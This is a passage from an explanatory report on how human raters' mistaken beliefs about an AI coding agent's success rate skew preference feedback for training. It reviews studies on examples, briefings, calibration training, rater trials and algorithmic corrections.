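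The two studies' results may differ because Pesenti and colleagues' participants could usually find the face themselves, so they had little need to form an opinion of the model. Raters who judge an unfinished rewrite can't check how it ends, so the cooking-video study probably applies better to them, though the effect it found was small. Shuffling the runs separately for each rater takes almost no effort and stops one unlucky order from biasing all the raters in the same direction.

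### Choosing and presenting the runs

The best examples come from the runs developers used to measure the success rate. A random draw is the easiest to defend, but it gives some raters a set with unusually many successes or failures. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the runs into groups and drawing a fixed number at random from each. Suppose half the rewrites involve small modules, which the agent finishes 80% of the time, and half involve large ones, which it finishes 40% of the time. If the runs are grouped by module size and outcome, a set of ten would contain four successes and one failure on small modules, and two successes and three failures on large ones. Every rater would see a 60% success rate and where failures are most common.

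Different raters should still get different runs. Otherwise one spectacular failure could colour everyone's opinion.

Rare failures need separate treatment. If the agent deletes a user's files in 1% of runs, a random set of ten runs will include no such run about 90% of the time. Deliberately putting one among the ten would make the problem look ten times as common as it is. Developers can instead show it as an extra example, labeled as happening in about 1 in 100 runs.

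#### Showing what really happened

Each example should end with a verified result, such as whether the code passed the hidden tests. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how little people may learn without one. Participants discussed science and logic questions with AI advisers, some of which always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later took the reliable adviser's side 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21%. When they never saw the correct answers, they sided with the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

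These participants were taking advice, not predicting whether an agent would finish a job. But a rater who reads the agent's cheerful closing message without ever seeing a test result is in much the same position as the participants who never saw the answers.

Verified results don't always stop people from trusting an unreliable adviser. In one of the experiments, students saw an adviser get four questions wrong, with the correct answer shown after each, and it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth. Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen a fifth question that each student felt unsure about. Raters may likewise forget the agent's record when they find code hard to judge, which is when they need it most.

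#### The number beside the examples

A summary rate gives raters information that they can't get from ten examples. Biswas and colleagues also suggest telling people how much evidence they have seen, for instance that their impression rests on only three examples. The summary has to describe the agent's performance on the work that raters will judge, because even an accurate count of the examples can misrepresent that performance.

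*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a study of anchoring in which the experimenters deliberately misled participants about an AI model's accuracy. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice trials on which this was true, but the model was right on only 66.5% of the test set. A developer could mislead raters in the same way by accident, by picking examples because they are clear or interesting and then reporting how many of them succeeded.

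For version 12, the text beside the examples could read:

> These ten runs are a sample of version 12's rewrites. In 200 rewrites like these, with two hours for each, it passed all the hidden tests 120 times (60%). Please judge its chances by the 60%, not by your memory of the ten runs.

#### Predicting before the result

Before revealing each of the ten results, Anthis and colleagues asked people to guess whether the diagram tool would succeed. They paid 10 cents for each correct guess and ended by showing people a summary of the tool's record. Developers could adapt this for raters, who would watch the opening of a rewrite, estimate the agent's chance of finishing, and then see the test result.

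This lets raters practise judging openings, which they will later have to compare, and gives developers ten estimates from each rater to score. A probability is better than a yes-or-no guess because a rater who believes 60% and one who believes 90% would both guess "yes". It is unknown whether predicting helps people learn, since everyone in the diagram experiment did it and there was no comparison group.

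Raters won't watch ten two-hour runs from start to finish, so developers will have to cut each run down to its opening and its result, perhaps with the moment where it went wrong. If each shortened run takes five minutes, ten would take 50 minutes and 30 would take two and a half hours. People seem to update slowly, so if raters also have the measured rate, watching the last 20 runs is probably a poor use of their time. Developers have to edit successes and failures by the same rule, because a ten-second failure is easier to forget than a five-minute success.

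### Where calibration becomes manipulation

Examples can distort raters' beliefs as well as correct them. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish the two uses by whether the examples represent what the agent really does. In what they call truthful calibration, developers show unfiltered runs from the current policy, including its limitations. In manipulation, developers use the same screen to show a misleading selection, for instance by hiding failures, so that raters will give the labels the developers want. Dandekar and colleagues object to manipulation because it undermines raters' autonomy and makes their feedback a less reliable signal for training. Selecting failures to make raters cautious would be just as manipulative as selecting successes.

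This is a good rule, but a developer could follow it and still mislead raters. The sample might be drawn at random from easy rewrites when the raters will judge hard ones, or from runs with a six-hour limit when the real limit is two hours. A sample of three random runs would also satisfy the rule, but a fifth of raters would see three successes. The rule therefore also needs to define the task and set a sensible sample size.

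Dandekar and colleagues don't describe how to check for manipulation, but an auditor could base a check on their definition. The most useful evidence would be a log of every run, including those that crashed or someone stopped early. Before the runs begin, the developers would also record the random seed (a starting number that lets anyone repeat a random draw) and how they will choose the examples. The auditor could then repeat the draw and check whether it produces the examples the raters saw.

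Without the log, an auditor could only compare success rates, which works badly for small sets. An agent with a 60% success rate will produce at least nine successes in ten random runs about one time in 20, so nine out of ten is suspicious but proves little. In 30 random runs, the same agent would produce at least 27 successes only about three times in 10,000.

A set with the right number of failures can still mislead raters if the developers have swapped serious failures for mild ones. To check for this, the auditor could draw fresh failures from the log, mix them with the ones raters saw, and ask reviewers to judge how serious each one is without telling them which set it came from.

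The auditor could also test the effect on raters directly by randomly assigning half of a new group to watch the developers' examples and half to watch a set the auditor had drawn and edited. All of them would then estimate the agent's success rate. If raters' estimates typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the auditor would need roughly 64 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups' averages. This is the most expensive check, but it could catch slanted editing or wording that the auditor couldn't find in the log.

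### New examples for a new version

Examples go out of date when training changes the agent. Dandekar and colleagues suggest alternating between training and collecting preferences, and showing raters runs from the newest policy each time. They point out that the only added step is running the current policy. Developers who measure that policy's success rate will already have these runs.

Examples from an old version can slow raters' adjustment to a new one. Suppose a rater watched 30 runs of version 12 and updated fully, so that they now put its chance of finishing a rewrite at 67.5%, with a prior strength of 40. Version 13 finishes 75% of rewrites. If the rater treats its runs as more evidence about the same agent, they will need to see 20 runs, 15 of them successful, to bring their belief back up to 70%. Until then they will keep choosing the patch, although the rewrite is now worth more.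 A rater who halved the weight of everything they knew about version 12 would need only about ten runs.

Telling people that a model is being updated may encourage them to set aside their first impressions of it. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants then heard that the model was being updated with users' feedback, and all groups completed the same second session, in which the model was 60% accurate. The groups agreed with the model about equally often in that session and gave it similar ratings afterwards.

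Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every group heard about the update. The final ratings also came after 40 more photographs, so an early difference could have faded by then. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, where people knew they were using the same AI throughout, beliefs carried over.

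When a new version of the model arrives, developers can replace all the examples, label the new ones with the version number, and show the old and new success rates side by side. If updates come too quickly for that, they should prioritize showing raters the new success rate, because it takes seconds to read, while ten new examples take most of an hour.

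## Which briefings, training and feedback improve raters' beliefs

A rater who reads that the agent finishes 60% of its rewrites may still believe it finishes 80%. Besides stating the number, developers can describe the agent's limits, explain how it works, teach raters where it fails or have them practice predicting its results. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on people who use AI. None of the participants were rating a model to train it, so developers will have to run their own trials before relying on the results.

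### Closer, not just lower

A briefing helps raters only if it brings their beliefs closer to the model's measured success rate, but many studies measure whether a briefing raised or lowered people's trust.

Suppose two raters think the agent finishes 90% and 60% of its rewrites, and it really finishes 60%. A stern warning lowers both estimates by 20 points, to 70% and 40%. This makes the first rater 20 points more accurate and the second 20 points less accurate, so the average size of their errors stays at 15 points. The average belief error, which counts overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, goes from +15 points to −5 and wrongly suggests that the raters became more accurate overall.

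Lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't improve discrimination either. Raters who lower their estimates by 20 points for every job still rank the jobs in the same order.

### Stating the accuracy and the limits

For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), an early experiment on setting expectations, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett built an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. They fixed its accuracy at 50% because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. Of the 116 participants in the analysis, 70 saw a gauge stating that the assistant was 50% accurate. The other 46 saw example sentences that explained how it makes decisions, and some of them also saw a slider for adjusting the assistant.

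The gauge lowered the average expectation from about 77% to 68%, only a third of the way to the true figure. Expectations in the group without the gauge rose from about 74% to 79%. This rise may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't test it separately, but explaining how a system works could also make people expect more of it.

In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to process 20 emails. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed meeting requests. Both versions were right on half of the emails, but people estimated the first version's accuracy at 71% and the second's at 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that false alarms bother people less because they can ignore a mistaken highlight, whereas they have to schedule a missed meeting by hand.

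The wording of the question may be another reason. The ends of the answer scale described how often the assistant detected meetings, and the first version detected 71% of the real requests (5 of 7), compared with 38% for the second (5 of 13). Some participants may have correctly judged how often each version detected meetings, which was not what the experimenters meant to ask.

#### Five introductions to a skin-cancer AI

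*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested the effects of examples and stated limits. The 418 participants, all in the UK, learned about an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. One group saw no examples, another saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, along with a demonstration that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Everyone then estimated how accurate each of 15 predictions was, with a bonus for the best estimators.

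It made no difference whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples. Showing people the AI's limits had a small and inconsistent effect. Ventura and colleagues compared people's accuracy estimates with six measures of the AI's performance. On four of the six, the size of the errors differed between the group that saw the limits and the group that saw no examples. The two groups didn't differ on a general trust questionnaire once the analysis adjusted for factors such as people's existing tendency to trust AI.

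The set of 15 cases that people happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introductions. It explained about 33% of the variation in how far their accuracy estimates were from the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with an AI has more influence than a briefing.

But much of that 33% may simply reflect that the AI did better on some sets of cases than on others. Someone who always gave the average estimate, 72%, would be off by 2 points on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and by 22 points on a set where it was 50% accurate, without having learned anything from either. The cases explained only about 7% of the variation in the estimates themselves, and the introductions explained another 5%. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, which may be why their judgments got no closer to the AI's performance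 over the 15 cases.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that a paragraph about the agent's weaknesses will improve raters' beliefs much by itself. It doesn't show that watching the agent would improve them more, because the participants, unlike raters, could not see how the agent's runs ended.

### Explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

A rater might use a coding agent's explanations of its decisions to predict what it will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this kind of prediction with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Each volunteer read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. They made the prediction first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and again after seeing it.

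Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Even if each phase had 700 independent predictions, the margin of error for the change in accuracy would be about 5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Part of the rise in confidence may come from practice, since the explanations came in the second phase.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 would also apply to the next question. Other explanations gave a plausible detail that had no bearing on the next answer, and some people abandoned a correct prediction because of it. A coding agent's account of why it chose a rewrite may be just as persuasive without helping raters predict whether the agent will finish.

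Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI judges, which gained far more from the explanations than human judges did: about 15 points for a stronger AI judge and 30 for a weaker one. The AI predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would have matched half the time. Developers who test a briefing on AI models first could therefore greatly overestimate how much it will help people.

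Explanations can help people who are able to check them, but they can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right working alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. After seeing an explanation, they got 48.8% right and were more confident.

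In a separate study, Cohen and colleagues asked 80 people to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw only an AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. The explanations made people better at accepting the AI's correct answers and replacing its wrong ones. An explanation of a logic answer contains the steps a reader needs to check. The study measured decisions made with an AI's help, not beliefs about its abilities, but the contrast suggests that a rater will get more from an explanation of finished code than from an agent's reasons for expecting to finish.

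### Showing a model's internal state

Instead of relying on what a model writes, developers could show raters measurements taken inside it. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display of this kind for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they recorded a small language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for replies that showed the trait, did the same for replies that showed its opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, v. If a is the model's activation just before it replies, its score on the trait is

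score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score rises as the model's internal state moves in the direction of the trait.

In the experiment, 246 people chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated it on each trait. One group had no display, a second saw scores calculated before the chat began, and a third saw scores that changed after every message. Karny and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from the model's average scores. Both displays reduced this error, by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and the changing display reduced it more than the fixed one. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, even though their ratings were less accurate than the other groups'.

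The displays showed people scores closely related to the answer key, so some improvement was almost inevitable. Karny and colleagues reply that participants still had to combine the changing scores into an overall judgment. The answer key also may not always have been right. One participant read the model's supportive replies, ignored the display and gave the model the top rating for empathy, although its internal empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but someone who cares about what the model writes might agree with the participant.

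A display for raters would need to predict whether a run will succeed. A model's internal confidence is a more promising signal than its empathy, because a study by Steyvers and colleagues found that internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people could. Before showing it to raters, developers would have to check that it also predicts whether an agent will finish a long job.

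### Practice with feedback

Telling people whether they were right does surprisingly little to improve their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier research in which neither this feedback nor payment by a proper scoring rule improved it. Successful programmes have mostly combined expert instruction with personal feedback. A trainer often needs at least 100 judgments from each person to estimate that person's errors.

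In the classic experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for Calibration* (1980), participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

Shorter training can also help. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues gave some forecasters in a series of tournaments about world events less than an hour of training in probability. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Raters might benefit less when they predict an agent's success, because these forecasters were predicting politics and much of their training covered general habits of reasoning.

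These results suggest adding a summary to the exercise in which raters watch the start of a run, estimate its chance of success and then see whether it passed. Seeing ten separate passes and failures may teach raters little about their own bias, but a summary such as "You gave 90% to 20 runs, and 12 of them passed" shows them the error directly. Most of the benefit may come from the first summary, so one good session, with a short check whenever the kind of work changes, could be more useful than a long course.

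#### Learning caution from an AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested a cheaper form of training. Its 300 participants estimated the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of their first 100 judgments and an AI's answer after each of the next 100, then took a test with no help.

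The AI was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration penalty falling from 0.063 to 0.041. When these participants said 90%, the cell was a blast about two-thirds of the time at the start and about three-quarters of the time by the test. Their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than that of the other groups, so they had become more cautious about every cell rather than learned which cells deserved more doubt.

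More caution would help raters who are overconfident about everything, but it could harm others. People in Dreyfuss and Raux's study underestimated ChatGPT on hard mathematics problems, so more caution would have made their estimates worse. Participants in the cell study judged pictures rather than an AI's abilities, and they took the test in the same session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

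Developers would mislead raters if they presented deliberately cautious figures for the agent as measurements. The paper recommends keeping an accurate probability available and disclosing any change made for teaching.

### Teaching where a model fails

Raters can't tell from an overall success rate which tasks the agent will fail. Onboarding teaches people a model's strengths and weaknesses before they start working with it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of these lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. A program searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model then describes each group.

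Each lesson starts with one case from a group. The learner answers it with the AI's help and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the whole group, see more examples from it, and learn how accurate people and the AI are on it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong. Stating the pattern outright makes sense because only half of the participants in Mozannar and colleagues' earlier experiment described such patterns accurately when they had to work them out themselves.

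When people had an AI's help spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, the lessons raised their accuracy by 5.2%. The lessons had no effect on accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Showing people advice on when to use the AI, without any lessons, made their answers worse.

These results measure the joint accuracy of a person and an AI, which can hide an improvement in the person's beliefs. Someone may learn that the AI is bad at a certain kind of question and still be unable to answer it without help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a different outcome measure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). They asked 20 people which of a set of questions they would use the AI for, taught them the descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' study, and asked about the same questions again.

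Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching raters, but it is weak evidence. It had no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice could explain some of the gain. Stringham and colleagues recruited doctoral students and their friends after a pilot with online workers produced mostly unusable answers.

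The lessons also made some predictions much worse. Prediction accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The lessons mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. On the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description from the lessons to questions it didn't clearly fit.

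#### Choosing a pattern to teach

Stringham and colleagues use two figures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = failures that fit the pattern / all failures

error ratio = failures that fit the pattern / successes that fit the pattern

Coverage shows how much of the problem the lesson addresses, and the error ratio shows how often the model fails when the pattern applies. The paper sets the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one failure for every two successes, but notes that the right threshold depends on the stakes.

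Suppose version 12 finished 120 of 200 rewrites, and 50 of its 80 failures were among the 70 rewrites that involved a database. The pattern "rewrites that involve a database" then has a coverage of 62.5% (50/80) and an error ratio of 2.5 (50/20). The agent finished 100 of the other 130 rewrites, or 77%, which is above the 70% break-even point.

Raters who know only the overall rate of 60% would choose the patch for all 200 bugs, for a total value of 800. Raters who know the pattern would choose the patch for the 70 database jobs and the rewrite for the other 130. The patches would be worth 280 and the rewrites 700, for a total of 980. Raters therefore need more than an accurate belief about the average to make the best choices.

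The example also shows that if the rule's boundary is unclear, the lesson should describe it slightly too broadly. Patching a module because a rater wrongly thinks it involves a database loses 1.4 points on average, while rewriting one because the rater hasn't noticed the database loses 8.3. Practice questions should include jobs just outside the boundary so that developers can see how far raters stretch the rule.

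Developers also have to find the patterns. When Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of a model's mistakes and asked what they had in common, its answers often came close to the known patterns. The search program from Mozannar and colleagues' study did worse on most of the same tests. Whichever method developers use, they should check each proposed pattern on new runs, because a few failures can look alike by chance.

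### Warnings and considering the opposite

Telling people to be careful is the easiest intervention, but it probably won't help much. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people evidence for and against the death penalty. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not stop them from favouring evidence on their own side. It worked much better to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

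A negative description of an AI can also fail to lower people's expectations. Kloft and colleagues (2024), in *AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same*, told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a letter-recognition task, although there was no AI. People expected to do better with it whichever description they had read, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower their expectations. Participants were predicting their own performance rather than an AI's success rate, but telling raters that "the agent can make mistakes" could easily have as little effect.

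An optimistic rater can consider the opposite by imagining that the rewrite has failed and writing down the most likely reason, while a pessimistic rater would imagine that it had succeeded. Since developers don't know in advance which way each rater errs, they could ask everyone for one reason the rewrite might fail and one reason it might succeed before asking for a probability. This takes a minute or two per task. It might also pull accurate raters towards 50%, and no published study seems to have tested it on beliefs about an AI agent.

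### The interventions side by side

The table leaves out studies that measured only decisions made with an AI's help, except Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, which Stringham and colleagues tested again.

| Intervention | Population | Outcome | Effect | Distance from real rating work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy (Kocielnik and colleagues) | 116 US online workers | Expected accuracy of an assistant that was right 50% of the time | 68% with the gauge, 79% without | Medium: a belief about an AI, but on a simple task |
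| Examples and stated limits (Ventura and colleagues) | 418 UK adults | Distance between people's judgments and the AI's performance | None from the type of example, small and inconsistent from limits | Medium: people judged predictions without seeing the results |
| Model's own explanations (Hong and Roth) | 28 volunteers | Predictions of the model's next answer | Accuracy up 2 points, confidence up 1.17 out of 5 | Medium: people predicted behaviour, but only short answers |
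| Display of internal activations (Karny and colleagues) | 246 US adults | Distance between trait ratings and internal scores | Error down 0.36 standard deviations | Far: personality traits, not success at tasks |
| Cautious AI probabilities (*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*) | 300 US online workers | Calibration of people's own judgments | Penalty down from 0.063 to 0.041, no special gain in discrimination | Far: judgments about cells, not about an AI |
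| Lessons on failures (Mozannar and colleagues) | Online workers from several countries | Accuracy of people working with an AI | Up 5.2% on traffic lights, no change on questions | Far: decisions, not beliefs |
| Lessons on failures (Stringham and colleagues) | 20 doctoral students and friends | Predictions of where the model fails | 18 of 20 improved, with no comparison group | Closest: a belief about success on particular tasks |

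On this evidence, the best briefing to try first would give raters the model's measured success rate on each main kind of task, teach them one or two well-verified failure patterns, and include a short practice session with a summary of each rater's errors. No study has tested all three together.

### Testing a briefing on one's own raters

Developers can test the new briefing by giving it to a random half of their raters. The other half should get a briefing of the same length about something else, such as the rating software, so that extra time and attention can't explain any difference between the groups. Developers should randomize by rater rather than by task, because raters will remember the briefing in later tasks. They can add groups to test other easy changes, such as presenting the agent in a less human-like way, but each group needs its own full set of raters.

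#### How many raters

Suppose raters currently make the choice that the agent's measured success rate supports 60% of the time, and the developers want to detect a rise to 70%. If every rating were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

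But one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so 15 ratings from one rater tell developers less than one rating from each of 15 people. If m is the number of ratings per rater and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, developers have to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 15 ratings each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 3.8. Each group needs 353 × 3.8, or about 1,341 ratings, which takes 90 raters. Asking each person for more ratings helps little. With 50 ratings each, a group would still need 77 raters, and no number of ratings per person would bring that below 71. A small pilot can show whether 0.2 is a reasonable guess for the correlation.

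#### Which comparisons to use

The trial should include both rewrites that the agent usually botches and rewrites that it nearly always finishes. If it included only the ones the agent usually botches, any briefing that made raters more pessimistic about the agent would seem to work. A good briefing will make raters choose the rewrite less often when the agent usually botches it and more often when the agent nearly always finishes it.

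Success rates of around 20% and 95% are suitable because raters with different values should mostly make the same choice at each rate. The break-even points in the earlier examples ran from 47% to 85%, and a rater with any break-even point in that range should choose the patch at 20% and the rewrite at 95%. Developers should draw the comparisons from a large pool, because a result from giving every rater the same 15 might not hold for other comparisons.

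#### What to measure

**Belief error.** After the comparisons, raters estimate the agent's chance of success on new seed questions. Developers should report the average signed error, the average absolute error, and discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate questions the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. If raters' average absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 12 points, 90 raters per group are enough to detect a 5-point improvement reliably. A second set of questions a week later would show whether the improvement lasts.

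The main result for preferences is the difference between the groups in how often raters choose the option that the measured rate supports. Developers should also include some comparisons of finished work, where beliefs about capability hardly matter. If the briefing changes those choices too, it may have changed what raters value or how much care they take.

Developers should plan the analysis in writing before they see the data, and include every rater they assigned, even those who paid little attention to the briefing. Dropping hesitant answers afterwards would repeat the weakness of the driving-video study.

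Better beliefs and different preferences are useful only if they lead to a better agent. To test this, developers can train one copy of the agent on each group's comparisons, with the same amount of data and the same settings, and compare how well the two copies do on new bugs. Two training runs on identical data can produce different agents, so each group's data needs several runs.

The success rate alone can mislead developers. An agent that learned to patch everything would succeed every time and earn 4 points per bug. In the database example, an agent that patched the 70 database jobs and attempted the other 130 rewrites would succeed on only 85% of bugs but earn 4.9 points per bug. Developers should also record which jobs the agent attempted and what the results were worth.

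This last step is expensive. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 runs per group. If each run takes two hours, that is nearly 3,000 hours of agent time per group. The trial's 1,350 comparisons per group may also be too few to change a large model noticeably. Developers can save money by first testing how several briefings affect beliefs and preferences, then collecting a larger set of comparisons and training models only for the best briefing and the control.

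## Fixing the rating rule or the learning algorithm instead

A briefing may fail to change what raters believe, and it goes out of date whenever the agent changes. Developers can instead try to keep those beliefs from affecting the training by teaching raters a rule for comparing behaviour, correcting for the beliefs in the learning algorithm, or asking questions that don't require a prediction. The experiments in this section asked people for feedback on an agent's behaviour, so they are closer to rating work than most of the evidence so far. But the agents were vehicles, robots and an elf in simple tasks, not language models.

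### Teaching raters a rule

Every learning algorithm assumes a rule for how raters choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people follow the assumed rule, whereas researchers usually look for the rule people follow naturally. They mainly tested two rules: partial return, which counts only the reward within the stretch of behavior being rated, and regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of perfect play. Neither rule depends on the agent's actual ability, so raters who followed one strictly could be wrong about that ability without affecting the training.

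Participants compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle usually lost a point or two per move, gained 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. Participants knew these values, but the algorithm had to learn them from their choices. The experimenters then checked how often the learned values produced a near-optimal driver, meaning one that achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving.

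| Intervention | People per group | Choices closer to the rule? | Near-optimal drivers more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each drive's partial return | 39, against 42 controls | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Showing each drive's regret | 43, against 42 controls | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training in partial return | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, less often |
| Training in regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
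| Training in partial return, then rating a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training in regret, then rating a new game | 10 | No | Yes |
| Asking which path has "better immediate outcomes" | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Asking which path reflects "better decision-making" | 9 | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

Showing people the numbers worked for both rules, but real developers can't do it, because they would need to know the values that the ratings are supposed to reveal.

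Training is possible, but it roughly doubled the time people needed. Those who learned to calculate regret and then switched to a new game found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return. Training in regret may also have had little to add, since untrained people's choices were already fairly close to those that regret would predict.

Getting raters to follow a rule more closely doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Adding a point to every step doesn't change which of two equally long drives scores higher, so partial return can't rule out a reward function that rewards the vehicle for driving on without ever arriving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame this kind of ambiguity for the poor driving that resulted when raters were trained to use partial return.

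Changing the question is easy, but the effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the experimenters asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, but the new wording significantly shifted people's preferences towards the regret rule instead.

The samples were also small. Each trained group's 500 choices came from only ten people, and the tests compared individual choices rather than people. The experimenters had already excluded 19 of 49 participants from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment, mostly for poor understanding or attention.

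Neither rule gives the right answer for the coding agent. Partial return rates the two openings equally, and regret favours the rewrite however often the agent fails. Asking raters which opening shows better decision-making wouldn't help either, because it leaves unclear whether the decision should suit a perfect agent or this one. Teaching raters a rule is more promising when most of what matters happens in the segment they see.

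### Correcting for beliefs in the algorithm

Developers could instead let raters choose as they like, then work out how much of each choice came from a belief. The methods below share one idea:

score = sum over possible outcomes of (believed chance of the outcome × its value to the rater)

The optimistic raters' score of 8 for the rewrite, for example, mixes their belief of 90% with their values. If developers could separate the two, they could keep the values and replace 90% with the measured 60%. This approach is attractive because it requires no extra training for raters and might let developers correct comparisons they have already collected.

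*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows why some correction is needed. The researchers asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan an elf's route to a cookie past dangerous holes. Some participants read that the ground was stable, while others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan.

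In the study, the instructions shifted people's feedback by an estimated total of about one standard deviation. Between a third and just over half of this shift came through changes in how likely people thought the elf was to slip. The rest may be because belief was measured crudely, or because people gave the feedback they thought was expected of them. The effect was similar whether people chose between routes, dragged a route to correct it or placed obstacles to make the elf replan, so replacing comparisons with corrections is unlikely to solve the problem.

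#### Beliefs about what comes next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model raters who consider both what has happened and what they expect to follow:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic([rewards in stretch 1 + V(end of 1)] − [rewards in stretch 2 + V(end of 2)])

V is the reward that the rater expects after a stretch ends. Assmus and colleagues later used a similar formula, but Marklund and Van Roy allow V to be wrong and estimate it along with the rewards.

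In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. An algorithm that assumes the rater understands the grid would infer that the left edge is valuable in itself. An algorithm that uses the formula above can attribute the preference to V and still learn that the rater only wants the treasure.

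Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated raters with the same goal, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same goal from both. But even on a grid of only 25 squares, it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower still when expectations about the future influenced the choices more.

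They also prove that the rewards can be separated from the beliefs, given enough comparisons from raters who choose by this formula. If raters with mistaken beliefs about the environment choose by regret instead, neither this model nor the two older ones reliably recovers what the raters want.

Raters also have to compare some endings, because the coding agent's two openings have earned no reward yet and comparing them reveals only what raters expect. Comparing finished rewrites, botched rewrites and patches would show developers how much raters value each result. Developers could then train the agent on those values, and the 60% would come from its real runs.

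#### Beliefs about the robot

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate raters' values and beliefs from their ratings of whole runs. In their example, a robot vacuum gets stuck on hardwood floors, and an owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for sensibly staying out of the living room.

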